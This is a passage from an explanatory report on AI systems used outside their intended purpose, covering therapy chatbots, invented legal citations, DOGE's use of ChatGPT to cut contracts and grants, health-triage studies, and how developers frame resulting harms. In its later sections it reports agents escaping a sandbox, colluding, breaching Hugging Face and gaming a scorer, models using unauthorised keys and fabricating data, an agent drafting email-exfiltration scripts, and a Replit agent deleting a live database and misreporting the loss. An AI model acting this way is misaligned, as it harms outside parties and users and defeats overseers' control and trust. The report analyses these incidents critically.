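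The other experiment was closer to therapy. A psychiatrist on the team wrote ten messages, two for each of five symptoms. In one, a person who has just lost their job asks about tall bridges in New York. An appropriate reply does not name any, but GPT-4o expressed sympathy, suggested contacting a professional and named a bridge. In another, the person believes they are dead, and none of the models told them they were alive.

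Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately 93 per cent of the time. GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models did so less than 80 per cent of the time overall, and GPT-4o only about 45 per cent of the time when the message suggested a delusion. Larger models were not clearly better. Five commercial therapy bots gave appropriate replies about half the time. Noni, the only one on a platform devoted to therapy, did worst, at around 40 per cent. Ten messages are too few to rank the bots, but enough to show that a product called a therapist can still be unsafe.

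Developers train assistants to answer the question and please the person asking. That suits most work, but a therapist sometimes has to ignore the literal question or contradict the client. Moore and colleagues suspect that the replies to delusions result from sycophancy, which OpenAI made worse in GPT-4o with an update in April 2025.

Many users nevertheless report that the chatbots help. In one survey that Moore and colleagues cite, almost half of American adults who used language models and had a diagnosed mental health condition had turned to a model for support. More than half of those found it helpful, while 9 per cent had received dismissive, incorrect or offensive replies. Some users of Replika, a companion app, say that it helped them not to act on suicidal thoughts. These are self-reports, and a survey can't reach people whom a chatbot harmed too badly for them to respond. But only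 48 per cent of Americans who need mental health care receive it, so many users would have no one to turn to without a chatbot. The ten messages were also deliberately hard cases, and most conversations about a bad week at work contain nothing like them.

An older case shows that even a system designed for mental health can end up being used outside its purpose. Researchers built Tessa, a chatbot for the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States, to lead people through a fixed programme for preventing eating disorders, with replies that humans had written in advance. They never meant it to replace a helpline. The company that ran Tessa later added software that generated answers. In 2023, as the charity prepared to close its staffed helpline, users reported that Tessa was giving them tips on counting calories and losing weight, which can make an eating disorder worse. The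 charity then took Tessa offline.

The main counterexample is Therabot, a language model that Heinz and colleagues fine-tuned on selected mental health conversations. In a randomised trial they reported in 2025, clients used it for four weeks, and their symptoms of a few common conditions improved more than those of people on a waiting list. According to Moore and colleagues, the team excluded anyone with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, used a second model to detect crises, and had clinicians read every message Therabot sent so they could correct bad advice.

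Moore and colleagues think these precautions weaken the result. The trial is weak evidence that a fine-tuned model is safe by itself, since the clients most likely to come to harm did not take part and clinicians were there to catch mistakes. It is much stronger evidence for a supervised service offered to suitable clients, because the team tested the supervision and screening along with the model. It does not show how Therabot compares with a human therapist or with ChatGPT, because the control group had neither. A company that used the same model without the clinicians could not cite the trial as support.

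### Legal research

Lawyers need quotations and references that are exactly right. A language model produces a reference one token at a time, like any other text, and its training text contains enough references that it can write a convincing case name, court and year whether or not the case exists. People call made-up references like these hallucinations.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. In 2023 the claimant's lawyers, who had limited access to a database of federal cases, used ChatGPT for research and filed a document that cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the other side asked about the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had defended the fake decisions instead of correcting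 the error.

That summary comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. It contained 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a software vendor that checked the page two days later. This is an increase of about five a day, although some of the additions may be older cases that Charlotin found only recently.

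The database can't show how often legal research with a chatbot goes wrong. Nobody knows how many documents lawyers write this way, and a false citation is listed only if somebody notices it and the court comments on it. Noticing and commenting may both have become more common as judges learned what to look for. Still, the number of recorded cases is growing fast. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* counts 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025.

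An analysis described by Legal Reader classified 3,609 errors in these documents. In 53 per cent the cited case did not exist, in 26 per cent the document misdescribed a real case, and in 20 per cent it attributed a false quotation to a judge. An invented case is fairly easy to catch because a search for it finds nothing, but catching a misdescribed case requires reading the decision. If models get better at naming real cases, the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

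People representing themselves accounted for 60 per cent of the American cases. They may not know that a chatbot can invent a case and, unlike the lawyers in *Mata*, they may have no colleague to ask.

Software companies also sell research tools built for lawyers, which retrieve real documents and then have a model write an answer from them. These tools invent things too, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites an article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that put the rate at 17 to 33 per cent for leading products. Retrieval cannot remove every error, because a model can misread a case it has been given. Designing the tools for legal research may have helped, but at those rates a lawyer still has to check everything.

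### Government decisions

In March 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, sent a software engineer, Sahil Lavingia, to the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). He had no experience in government or health care. An executive order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and he thought this was impossible to do by hand. On his second day he finished a program that used OpenAI models to find contracts the VA could do without, which it labelled "munchable".

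ProPublica obtained the code and reported in June 2025 on how it worked. The program sent each contract to a model twice, first to extract details such as its value and then to decide whether the department could cancel it. Both times the model received only the first 10,000 characters of the contract, or about 2,500 words. The instructions were to spare "direct patient care" and to flag services that staff could easily provide themselves. They contained almost nothing about how the department works, which contracts the law requires or what a reasonable price would be.

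The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued around 1,100 of them at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct figures were in public databases. The program flagged internet connections because they were several steps removed from treating patients. A hospital can't treat many patients without the internet, but the instructions didn't include that fact.

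The way DOGE revised the instructions made this worse. ProPublica found that every clarification based on past mistakes dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag, rather than contracts it had flagged wrongly. Lavingia thought one set of changes probably came from a colleague who had complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. Correcting only one kind of error makes the other kind more likely, whatever model is used.

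How much harm followed is uncertain. ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts on the list that the VA had since cancelled, including one to maintain a gene sequencer used in cancer research, but that does not prove the program caused the cancellations. The department said that its staff, including contracting experts, reviewed every decision several times. Lavingia said that staff had corrected his program's errors, and that he would never recommend acting on its output without checking it. ProPublica later reported that Democrats on a Senate committee had identified 655 cancelled contracts, and that the department's lists were incomplete and inaccurate. Without a full list, outsiders can't tell how good the human review was.

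The second case is better documented because it went to court. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) funds museums, archives and scholars, and usually decides on grants through expert review. In 2025 two DOGE employees took over choosing which grants to end. They were looking for projects connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and according to HBCU Gameday's *Chat GPT used by DOGE to cut funding at HBCU* (2026), they asked ChatGPT about more than 1,100 grants.

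The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Lawsuit says DOGE used ChatGPT to tag Jewish-themed humanities grants as ‘DEI’* (2026) reproduces the request, in which DOGE employees asked ChatGPT whether each grant description related "at all" to DEI. They required an answer of fewer than 120 characters that began with yes or no. Justin Fox, one of the employees, testified that he had not defined DEI for the model and did not know how it interpreted the term.

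ChatGPT flagged an anthology of Holocaust stories by Soviet Jewish writers as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). It also flagged a North Carolina museum's application for a grant to replace its heating and cooling system. The application, quoted in Black Enterprise's *ChatGPT Flagged A Museum HVAC Replacement Grant As DEI* (2026), mentioned "greater access to its collections". ChatGPT's answer changed this to access for "diverse audiences", words that do not appear in the quoted passage. The museum lost the $349,000 grant but recovered about 70 per cent of the money.

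The model made up a connection for the museum, but it arguably answered the question it received about the anthology. Almost any project about a people or a religion relates to diversity in some way, and the words "at all" meant that even a slight connection counted. Fox defended that sort of result, testifying that ChatGPT had correctly classified a study of violence against women during the Holocaust because the work focused on Jewish culture and women's voices. A more accurate model would probably have flagged many of the same grants.

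In May 2026, federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled that DOGE's grant terminations were unlawful. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) reports that she found the process did not even resemble the agency's normal review. The government had argued that ChatGPT, not its officials, had chosen the grants. According to IBTimes UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants*, she rejected this argument and called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument". ChatGPT may not account for all of the more than 1,400 cancellations, because DOGE staff also searched for keywords and wanted to save money.

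### Why nobody stopped the mistakes

In each of these settings, somebody could have caught the errors before they did any harm. Several things made that less likely.

Well-written text used to be fairly good evidence that its author had done the work. Before language models, inventing six court decisions with quotations and internal references would have taken longer than finding real ones, so a judge had some reason to trust a neatly referenced document. A model produces invented decisions as quickly as real ones. It also produces a calm paragraph about a headache, or a one-line reason for ending a grant, equally quickly whether it is right or wrong. Readers who still treat good writing as evidence of work will trust this text too much, and they can't easily stop, because nobody has time to verify everything they read.

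The people who had the necessary background were often not the ones using the model. Michael McDonald, the acting chair of the humanities agency, did not agree that the Holocaust counted as DEI, but he testified that he hadn't known DOGE was using ChatGPT. Nurses could have told Lavingia which equipment they needed. In the medical trial, the participants had all the facts because the researchers had written them down, but they did not know which were important.

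The models also gave no sign that they were being used outside the work their makers had tested. One contract at the VA paid for the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The model recorded every field as "not found", then recommended cancelling the contract on the grounds that there was no evidence of direct clinical support. Missing context is sometimes easy to detect even when the model gives no warning. In this case, a few lines of ordinary code could have set aside any contract with empty fields for a person to read.

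Finally, people assumed that somebody or something else would do the checking. In a trademark case in New York, a lawyer ran a document through three rounds of AI review but never looked up the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases in it did not exist. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that after further false citations, the judge entered judgment against the lawyer's client and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 in fees. Another round of AI review is a poor check because a model that can invent a case can also miss an invented one. The judge objected to lawyers refusing to verify the results, not to their using AI for research and writing.

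Law is the easiest of these fields to check, because the cases are in databases and opposing lawyers are paid to find mistakes. This is one reason Charlotin's list has 2,184 entries, while there is no comparable list of people whom a chatbot wrongly told to stay at home. A patient who follows a chatbot's advice to lie down in a dark room has no opponent to check it, and if she recovers, she may never learn that the advice was bad. The large number of known errors in law therefore doesn't mean that models do worse there than in medicine.

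### From unplanned use to official product

An unplanned use can become popular enough that a model's maker builds a product for it. GPT-3's unplanned ability to program led OpenAI to build Codex, and the same has now happened with health. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* reports that, by OpenAI's account, about a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users were asking a health question each week. OpenAI had warned against using its general assistant for questions such as those about chest pain, but in January 2026 it launched ChatGPT Health to answer health questions.

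The new label changes what users can reasonably expect, but not necessarily the quality of the advice. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested how the product performed soon after its launch at triage, which means deciding how urgently somebody needs care. The researchers wrote 60 cases and ran each in 16 versions, which gave 960 responses. The versions differed in details such as the patient's race and sex or whether the message played down the symptoms. Three doctors had already decided how urgent each case was.

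ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions. But it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52 per cent of the responses that the study counted as clear emergencies. These involved diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma that was close to respiratory failure. Messages that played down the symptoms shifted the advice strongly towards less urgent care. According to DHInsights, ChatGPT Health sometimes identified the dangerous signs in its explanation but still recommended seeing a doctor in a day or two. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), a newer set of triage tests, it was also too cautious in 64.8 per cent of the cases that people could safely manage at home, which wastes patients' time and adds to crowding in emergency departments.

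The 52 per cent figure attracted a lot of attention and a detailed reply. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out that it rests on only four of the 60 cases, each tested in 16 versions. ChatGPT Health gave advice that was not urgent enough in 33 of those 64 responses. Unlike an ordinary conversation with a health chatbot, the test also made it choose one of four letters, from A for staying at home to D for going to the emergency department now, and forbade it to ask questions.

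They could not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in Australia, so they gave the basic version of each case to six leading general models. For the four emergencies, the share of answers that were not urgent enough depended heavily on the format:

| How the researchers presented the case | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|
| Original exam-style request, answer by letter | 17% |
| Message in a patient's words, free answer | 50% |
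| Message in a patient's words, answer by letter | 21% |

The critics had suspected that the artificial format made models look worse, and their first, smaller experiment supported this. On an asthma case of their own, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to give a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. But in the larger replication, free answers did worst. All the free answers that failed advised the patient to see somebody the same day. The four-letter scale has no same-day option, so the scorers recorded these answers as C, which means within 24 to 48 hours. Many of the free answers also told the patient to go to the emergency department if some further sign was present, but the test ended after one reply, so there was no way to follow this up.

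The reply shows that 52 per cent is not a dependable estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, but it does not show that the product is safe. Advice to see a doctor today may still be too slow for somebody close to respiratory failure, and a rate of 17 per cent would also be alarming. Across all 60 basic cases, ChatGPT Health's answers were acceptable in 80.0 per cent and the six general models' in 81.8 per cent. The difference is too small to matter, but it gives no sign that the dedicated product was better at triage than an ordinary assistant.

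Both studies used single messages, but patients have longer conversations with chatbots. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested three health chatbots with simulated users who matched the intended users in language, circumstances and habits. One chatbot supported people with hearing problems in South Africa, one coached people with diabetes in Kenya, and one decided who was eligible for a respiratory programme in India. The chatbots correctly recognised emergencies but backed down later in the conversation. A test with one question would have missed this, and users would have given higher satisfaction ratings for it because people like to hear that they needn't go to hospital. The developers fixed the faults before releasing the new safety features or expanding the services. Because a model plays the patient, such a test can find faults but can't establish that real patients would be safe.

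Google tested a chatbot that took medical histories from 98 real patients while doctors watched every conversation. The doctors never had to stop one on the safety grounds they had set beforehand, although they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The study took place at one hospital, was paid for by Google's parent company and had no comparison group. By the rule of three, no stoppages in 98 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. Taking a history is also a narrower job than telling somebody whether to go to hospital, and these patients, like Therabot's clients, had a clinician monitoring their conversations.

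## How do developers describe the side effects, and what do critics reply?

When a chatbot gives dangerous advice or an agent deletes a customer's files, the company behind it tends to say that the technology surprised everyone, that the harm was a by-product of some task, that the product had a fault, or that the customer misused it. Any of these explanations can be true, but they have different implications for who could have foreseen the harm, which can decide who has to pay for it.

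### Abilities that nobody knew about

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research before he co-founded Anthropic, told a conference on generative AI how GPT-3 had surprised its developers. *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* (Matuschak, 2023) reproduces a press report of his remarks. During training, OpenAI found that the model could speak Italian and program in Python. After release, it learned from a user's tweet that the model could also make websites in JavaScript. Amodei said that a million people have to use a model before its developers discover some of its abilities. He worried that a company could build a model that was very good at cyberattacks without knowing it.

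Developers' tests can miss a rare ability that users later find. Suppose one request in 200,000 reveals a certain ability. A team that tries 1,000 requests has about a 0.5 per cent chance of finding it, but if a million users make one request each, the chance that at least one of them finds it is more than 99 per cent. OpenAI has made a similar point about failures. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) argues that some "unknown unknowns" appear only in real use, and describes how a model can find them by studying how users respond to its answers.

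But this calculation assumes the testers are guessing blindly. A team that already knew the model could write Python had an obvious reason to try JavaScript. OpenAI had even listed code autocompletion among the likely uses of its predecessor, GPT-2.

Critics mainly reply that a lot of harm comes from things a model can't do, and that people predicted much of it. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar and colleagues complain that debates about AI usually assume the product works. They sort failures into tasks that no system could do, engineering mistakes, breakdowns after deployment and false claims by sellers. None of these requires a hidden ability. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* got into trouble because ChatGPT couldn't do legal research, although it wrote as if it could.

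Shah and Bender came close to predicting that case in *Situating Search*, published in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Replying to proposals that language models should replace search engines, they warned that a model can produce false statements in fluent, authoritative prose, and that a single answer takes away the sources a reader would use to judge it. OpenAI had already ruled out uses that depend on the text being true in its model card for GPT-2. The developer and its critics therefore both knew about the danger, while customers were the least likely to know.

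But a general warning such as "The model will sometimes make things up" is of limited use to a hospital, which needs to know how often this will happen and which patients will believe it. Critics also make many predictions, and people remember the ones that came true. Very few people would have guessed that training a model on insecure code could lead it to recommend hiring a hitman. Amodei's argument is a poor excuse for false citations, but it applies best to surprises like this one, which are a reason to watch models closely after release.

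### A by-product of the task

On 16 July 2026, the model-hosting company Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

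OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had been giving its models a difficult test of hacking skills. The agents were supposed to work separately, on computers without internet access. They found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet and broke into several outside systems while looking for help with the test. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

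Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private collections of code. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets such as passwords and keys. OpenAI says none of this affected its products or customers' data.

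OpenAI's technical report, as quoted by the Hindustan Times, called the models' actions "unintended" and a "byproduct" of their attempts to solve the test. People at Hugging Face mostly agreed. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious.

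The description fits Amodei and colleagues' account of side effects. An agent rewarded only for its test result has no more reason to spare another company's servers than their robot had to spare the vase. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on any of the tasks. About 1,200 of them used the message board and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to find out how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. They had read that the program would check how they got their answers, but OpenAI's version didn't, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

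Some agents wrote that the attack was unethical and took no part in it. Another noted that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, then went ahead after a different agent posted "GO". A tester who had watched only one of the agents that refused would have been very reassured about the model.

### What OpenAI could have foreseen

Calling a harm a by-product explains how it came about, but doesn't show that it was hard to foresee. Smoke is a by-product of running a factory, for example, and the owner expects it. OpenAI's account includes a good deal of evidence that the company could have expected trouble of this kind. It refers to work from a decade earlier on a boat-racing game, in which a program collected the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. Researchers call this reward hacking, and OpenAI says it constantly looks for new examples.

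OpenAI also knew that parts of the test might be impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had given some agents far more computing time than its customers get. The longer they worked on a task they couldn't solve, the more likely some of them were to try something forbidden.

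OpenAI's staff had warnings about this particular set of models as well. Axios and OpenAI give these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI could see | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team noticed an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Those in charge of the July response didn't know how important this was |
| 27 June | A security tool gave an alert, which staff traced to the message board | Staff on call decided that the test could continue |
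| 5 July | Agents had overloaded a shared service and put it out of action | Staff repaired the service and restarted the tests |
| 19 July | A tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts | Staff began to stop the tests, and connected the agents to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents attacked Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI took about a week to find out. It already had software that checks agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded the models for getting round restrictions, so "unintended" is an accurate description of the behaviour, even though OpenAI's own training had taught the models part of it.

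Some of what happened was still hard to predict. OpenAI had tested the barrier around the agents, but the agents got through it by combining previously unknown flaws. The scale of their cooperation was also new. By the end of June, a careful company could have seen that agents were escaping their limits, even if it couldn't have predicted that Hugging Face would be the victim.

### By-product or loss of control?

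At a conference in November 2026, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, instead cited the breach as an example of the "significant loss of control events" that he said were already happening. According to the Hindustan Times, a scientific panel set up by the United Nations defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

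By that definition, Russell has a good case. For about a week, nobody at OpenAI could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because nobody there knew about it. But the loss of control was temporary, and staff began shutting the tests down once they noticed. Russell also said the agents had taken over a big chunk of OpenAI's computing infrastructure, while the company describes full access to one research cluster. Outsiders can't easily check which account is more accurate.

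The breach can be described as both a "by-product" and a "loss of control", since the first term is about why the agents acted and the second is about whether anybody could stop them. OpenAI itself called the breach a "warning shot" and wrote that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. Russell says that such incidents have begun. He also asked when somebody should have known that the agents had got out, and describing the breach as a "by-product" tends to draw attention away from that question.

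Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, made a related complaint in July 2026 about another OpenAI disclosure. He praised the company for publishing it, but wrote that getting round restrictions to finish a task, when the user obviously wouldn't want that, is the most classic failure in the field. Writers on AI safety have described it for years.

Critics also point out how little the outside reviewers could examine. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at 7 to 13 July. According to Greenblatt, they could study what the agents did and wrote, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough, how far the intrusion went or whether the planned repairs would work. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, so they could not confirm it. They took no payment and praised the company for sharing about 1,300 transcripts, which is more than outsiders usually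 get.

According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should examine which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had taught the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies dealt with the real causes. METR accepts that this could take months. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noticed that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents. Small changes of wording can alter what a model does, so somebody trying to work out whether the behaviour was predictable would want to read those instructions.

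### Cases that don't fit the description

In September 2026 OpenAI published six more examples of what it called "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. Several look like by-products of a task. A user asked an unreleased model for a list of large lakes, with a web page as the source. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that the model worked out the right answer with a short program, so it had no page to cite. It then put its own file on the internet and cited that. Another model, looking for earnings figures in a California county, used somebody's exposed access key without permission. When it still couldn't find the figures, it made them up.

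Other cases are harder to explain this way. A model can read only so much text at once, so on long jobs the software has it write a summary and continue from that. In 27 of these summaries, an unreleased model added instructions to disregard its normal constraints when it continued. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, quotes one that told the model to feel "no obligation to be subservient", which has no obvious use in completing a task.

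According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that an agent whose working text had been reset wrote scripts for secretly copying outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts, and no email went out. OpenAI suspected, but wasn't certain, that this was linked to training meant to help models resist prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in text that the model will read. If so, the scripts were a by-product of a safety measure and unrelated to any user's goal.

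Anthropic's incidents show another limit of the description. Between July and September, the company disclosed four cases in which people had mistakenly left its models connected to the internet during security tests. In one, a model reached a real business with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. The model was pursuing its assigned task, but the harm also depended on a human mistake in setting up the test. Checking the connection beforehand would have prevented the harm without any need to predict the model's behaviour.

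OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing cases that reflect badly on it. It says that outsiders need evidence they can examine, and it has set up a procedure for releasing reports before it has fully solved a problem. Any employee can propose a case, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, though technical staff decide whether to publish it. The procedure is voluntary, and OpenAI began it after researchers and journalists were first to report that its agents were using a German wiki as a message board. The company also warns that the six reports don't show how often such incidents happen.

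### A fault in the product

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, was building an application with an agent sold by Replit. He had told it to make no more changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records of more than a thousand executives and companies. It then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said publicly that this was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He promised that Replit would automatically separate the development database from the live one and add a mode in which customers could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. This is how a company talks about a faulty product, accepting the blame while implying that an engineer can find and remove the defect.

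Critics reply that the model didn't need a defect to cause harm. Its behaviour varies, so sooner or later it will do the wrong thing with any power it has. If an agent ignores an instruction to leave the data alone in one session out of 10,000, and customers start 50,000 sessions a day, about five customers will lose their data every day. A better model might reduce that to one a week. Only software that blocks the command can reduce it to zero, because written instructions influence a model's behaviour but can't prevent it from acting.

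By separating the databases, Replit in effect conceded most of this criticism. The separation doesn't make the agent more obedient, but it limits the damage when the agent disobeys. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder had already advised in 1975 that every program should have only the permissions it needs for its job, so that a mistake does limited damage. A database administrator in 2025 could have objected to the original arrangement without knowing anything about language models.

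Lemkin had some warning too, since he had been complaining in public that the agent ignored instructions and filled gaps with invented data. But Replit sold the product to people who can't program. They can hardly be expected to know which permissions are dangerous, and the company was in a much better position to know.

An agent without permission to change live data can't repair it, which leaves more work for customers who pay for agents because they want less. Asking the user to approve each deletion is a compromise, although people who have approved 50 harmless requests may not read the next one. Backups are less annoying, and in this case a backup rescued the data.

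When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had panicked, and many news reports repeated the remark. It is poor evidence about the cause, because a language model writes an explanation of its mistake the same way it writes anything else. Its training text includes many apologies from people who deleted databases, and they often say that they panicked.

### Misuse by the customer

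Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide in April 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which can make a company liable for a defective product even if the company was careful.

The family alleges that ChatGPT coached Adam to kill himself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that, according to the complaint, he gradually began to talk to it about his life, and it took on the role of "confidant and therapist". The family says OpenAI could have detected and stopped the dangerous conversations but chose not to, even though it used similar technology to block requests for copyrighted material. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

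OpenAI answered in November 2025, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of serious risk factors going back several years before he used it. OpenAI also blamed misuse, including "unintended" and "unforeseeable" use of the product, and pointed to its terms, which required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT the way the company had programmed it to work.

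The word "unforeseeable" matters legally in a case like this because, under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence to strict liability only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. Lawyers also list every defence that might apply, so the word may not reflect OpenAI's considered view of what happened.

Forbidding a use looks like weak evidence that a company didn't foresee it, because the company must have thought of the use to forbid it. OpenAI wrote in its account of the GPT-4o update that its safety tests before release covered suicide. People were also confiding in much simpler programs long before ChatGPT. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote a chatbot called ELIZA in the 1960s, was disturbed by how readily people treated it as a therapist, and said so in a 1976 book. On the day the family sued, OpenAI admitted in a post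 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The public evidence doesn't show when the company first learned this, which could matter a great deal at a trial.

The more than 100 referrals suggest that the safeguards often worked, but they could also mean that the system detected danger more than 100 times and the conversation continued. Which reading is fairer depends on what else ChatGPT wrote, which most people can't check. OpenAI (2025) says that the complaint quoted selected portions of the chats that need more context, and that the company gave the transcripts to the court under seal. A December update said that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

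Whether the harm was foreseeable is also a separate issue from whether ChatGPT caused it. A jury could decide that OpenAI should have expected teenagers to confide in ChatGPT, and still find that Adam would have died even if he had never used it. OpenAI's strongest arguments are about causation, and a court has yet to weigh them.

The case is still at an early stage. In January 2026 a judge combined it with 12 others to be handled together, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and the families' lawyers told the court there could soon be 50 or more. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expected the litigation to last years. In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the families' side, according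 to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight American states also announced separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the accusations resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta. OpenAI may find it harder with each new lawsuit to call such claims unforeseeable, since a company that has received dozens of complaints about one kind of harm knows that people allege it.

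### Why a court might ignore the description

The best-known decision on a chatbot's mistakes came from a dispute with Air Canada over a few hundred dollars. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to its answer, he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after the journey, and Air Canada refused to pay.

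In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. A tribunal in British Columbia understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It ruled that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was less reliable than another. It awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees.

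Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the decision doesn't show whether the chatbot used a language model. This didn't affect the result. The tribunal asked whether the company had been careful, and didn't have to decide whether the wrong answer was a surprise, a by-product or a fault. A federal judge reasoned similarly when rejecting the government's claim that ChatGPT had chosen which humanities grants to cancel.

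The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the case was easy in one respect because Air Canada both ran the chatbot and wrote the policy that the chatbot misstated. If a bank rents a model, adds instructions, and a customer gets bad advice, the bank may blame the developer and the developer may blame the instructions. *Moffatt* suggests that the customer can hold the bank responsible, but it gives little guidance on how the two companies should share the cost.

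### "Intended purpose" in European law

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, addresses some of this in advance. It defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documents. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is any use outside that purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Such misuse need not be malicious or even careless. For example, it may include asking a general assistant about chest pain because the doctor's surgery is closed.

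Under these definitions, a company can't avoid responsibility just by writing a narrow list of approved uses. Once they apply, the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, will require providers to consider the dangers of a system's intended purpose and of its reasonably foreseeable misuse. If a quarter of OpenAI's users do something every week that its terms forbid, the ban is not good evidence that this use was unforeseeable.

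Most of the high-risk categories depend on a system's intended purpose. A tool sold for ranking job applicants is high-risk, but a general assistant sold for "writing, learning and brainstorming" usually isn't, even though some employer will certainly paste CVs into it. The duty to plan for foreseeable misuse applies to high-risk systems, so it may not cover the product that people are most likely to use for tasks its developer didn't plan for.

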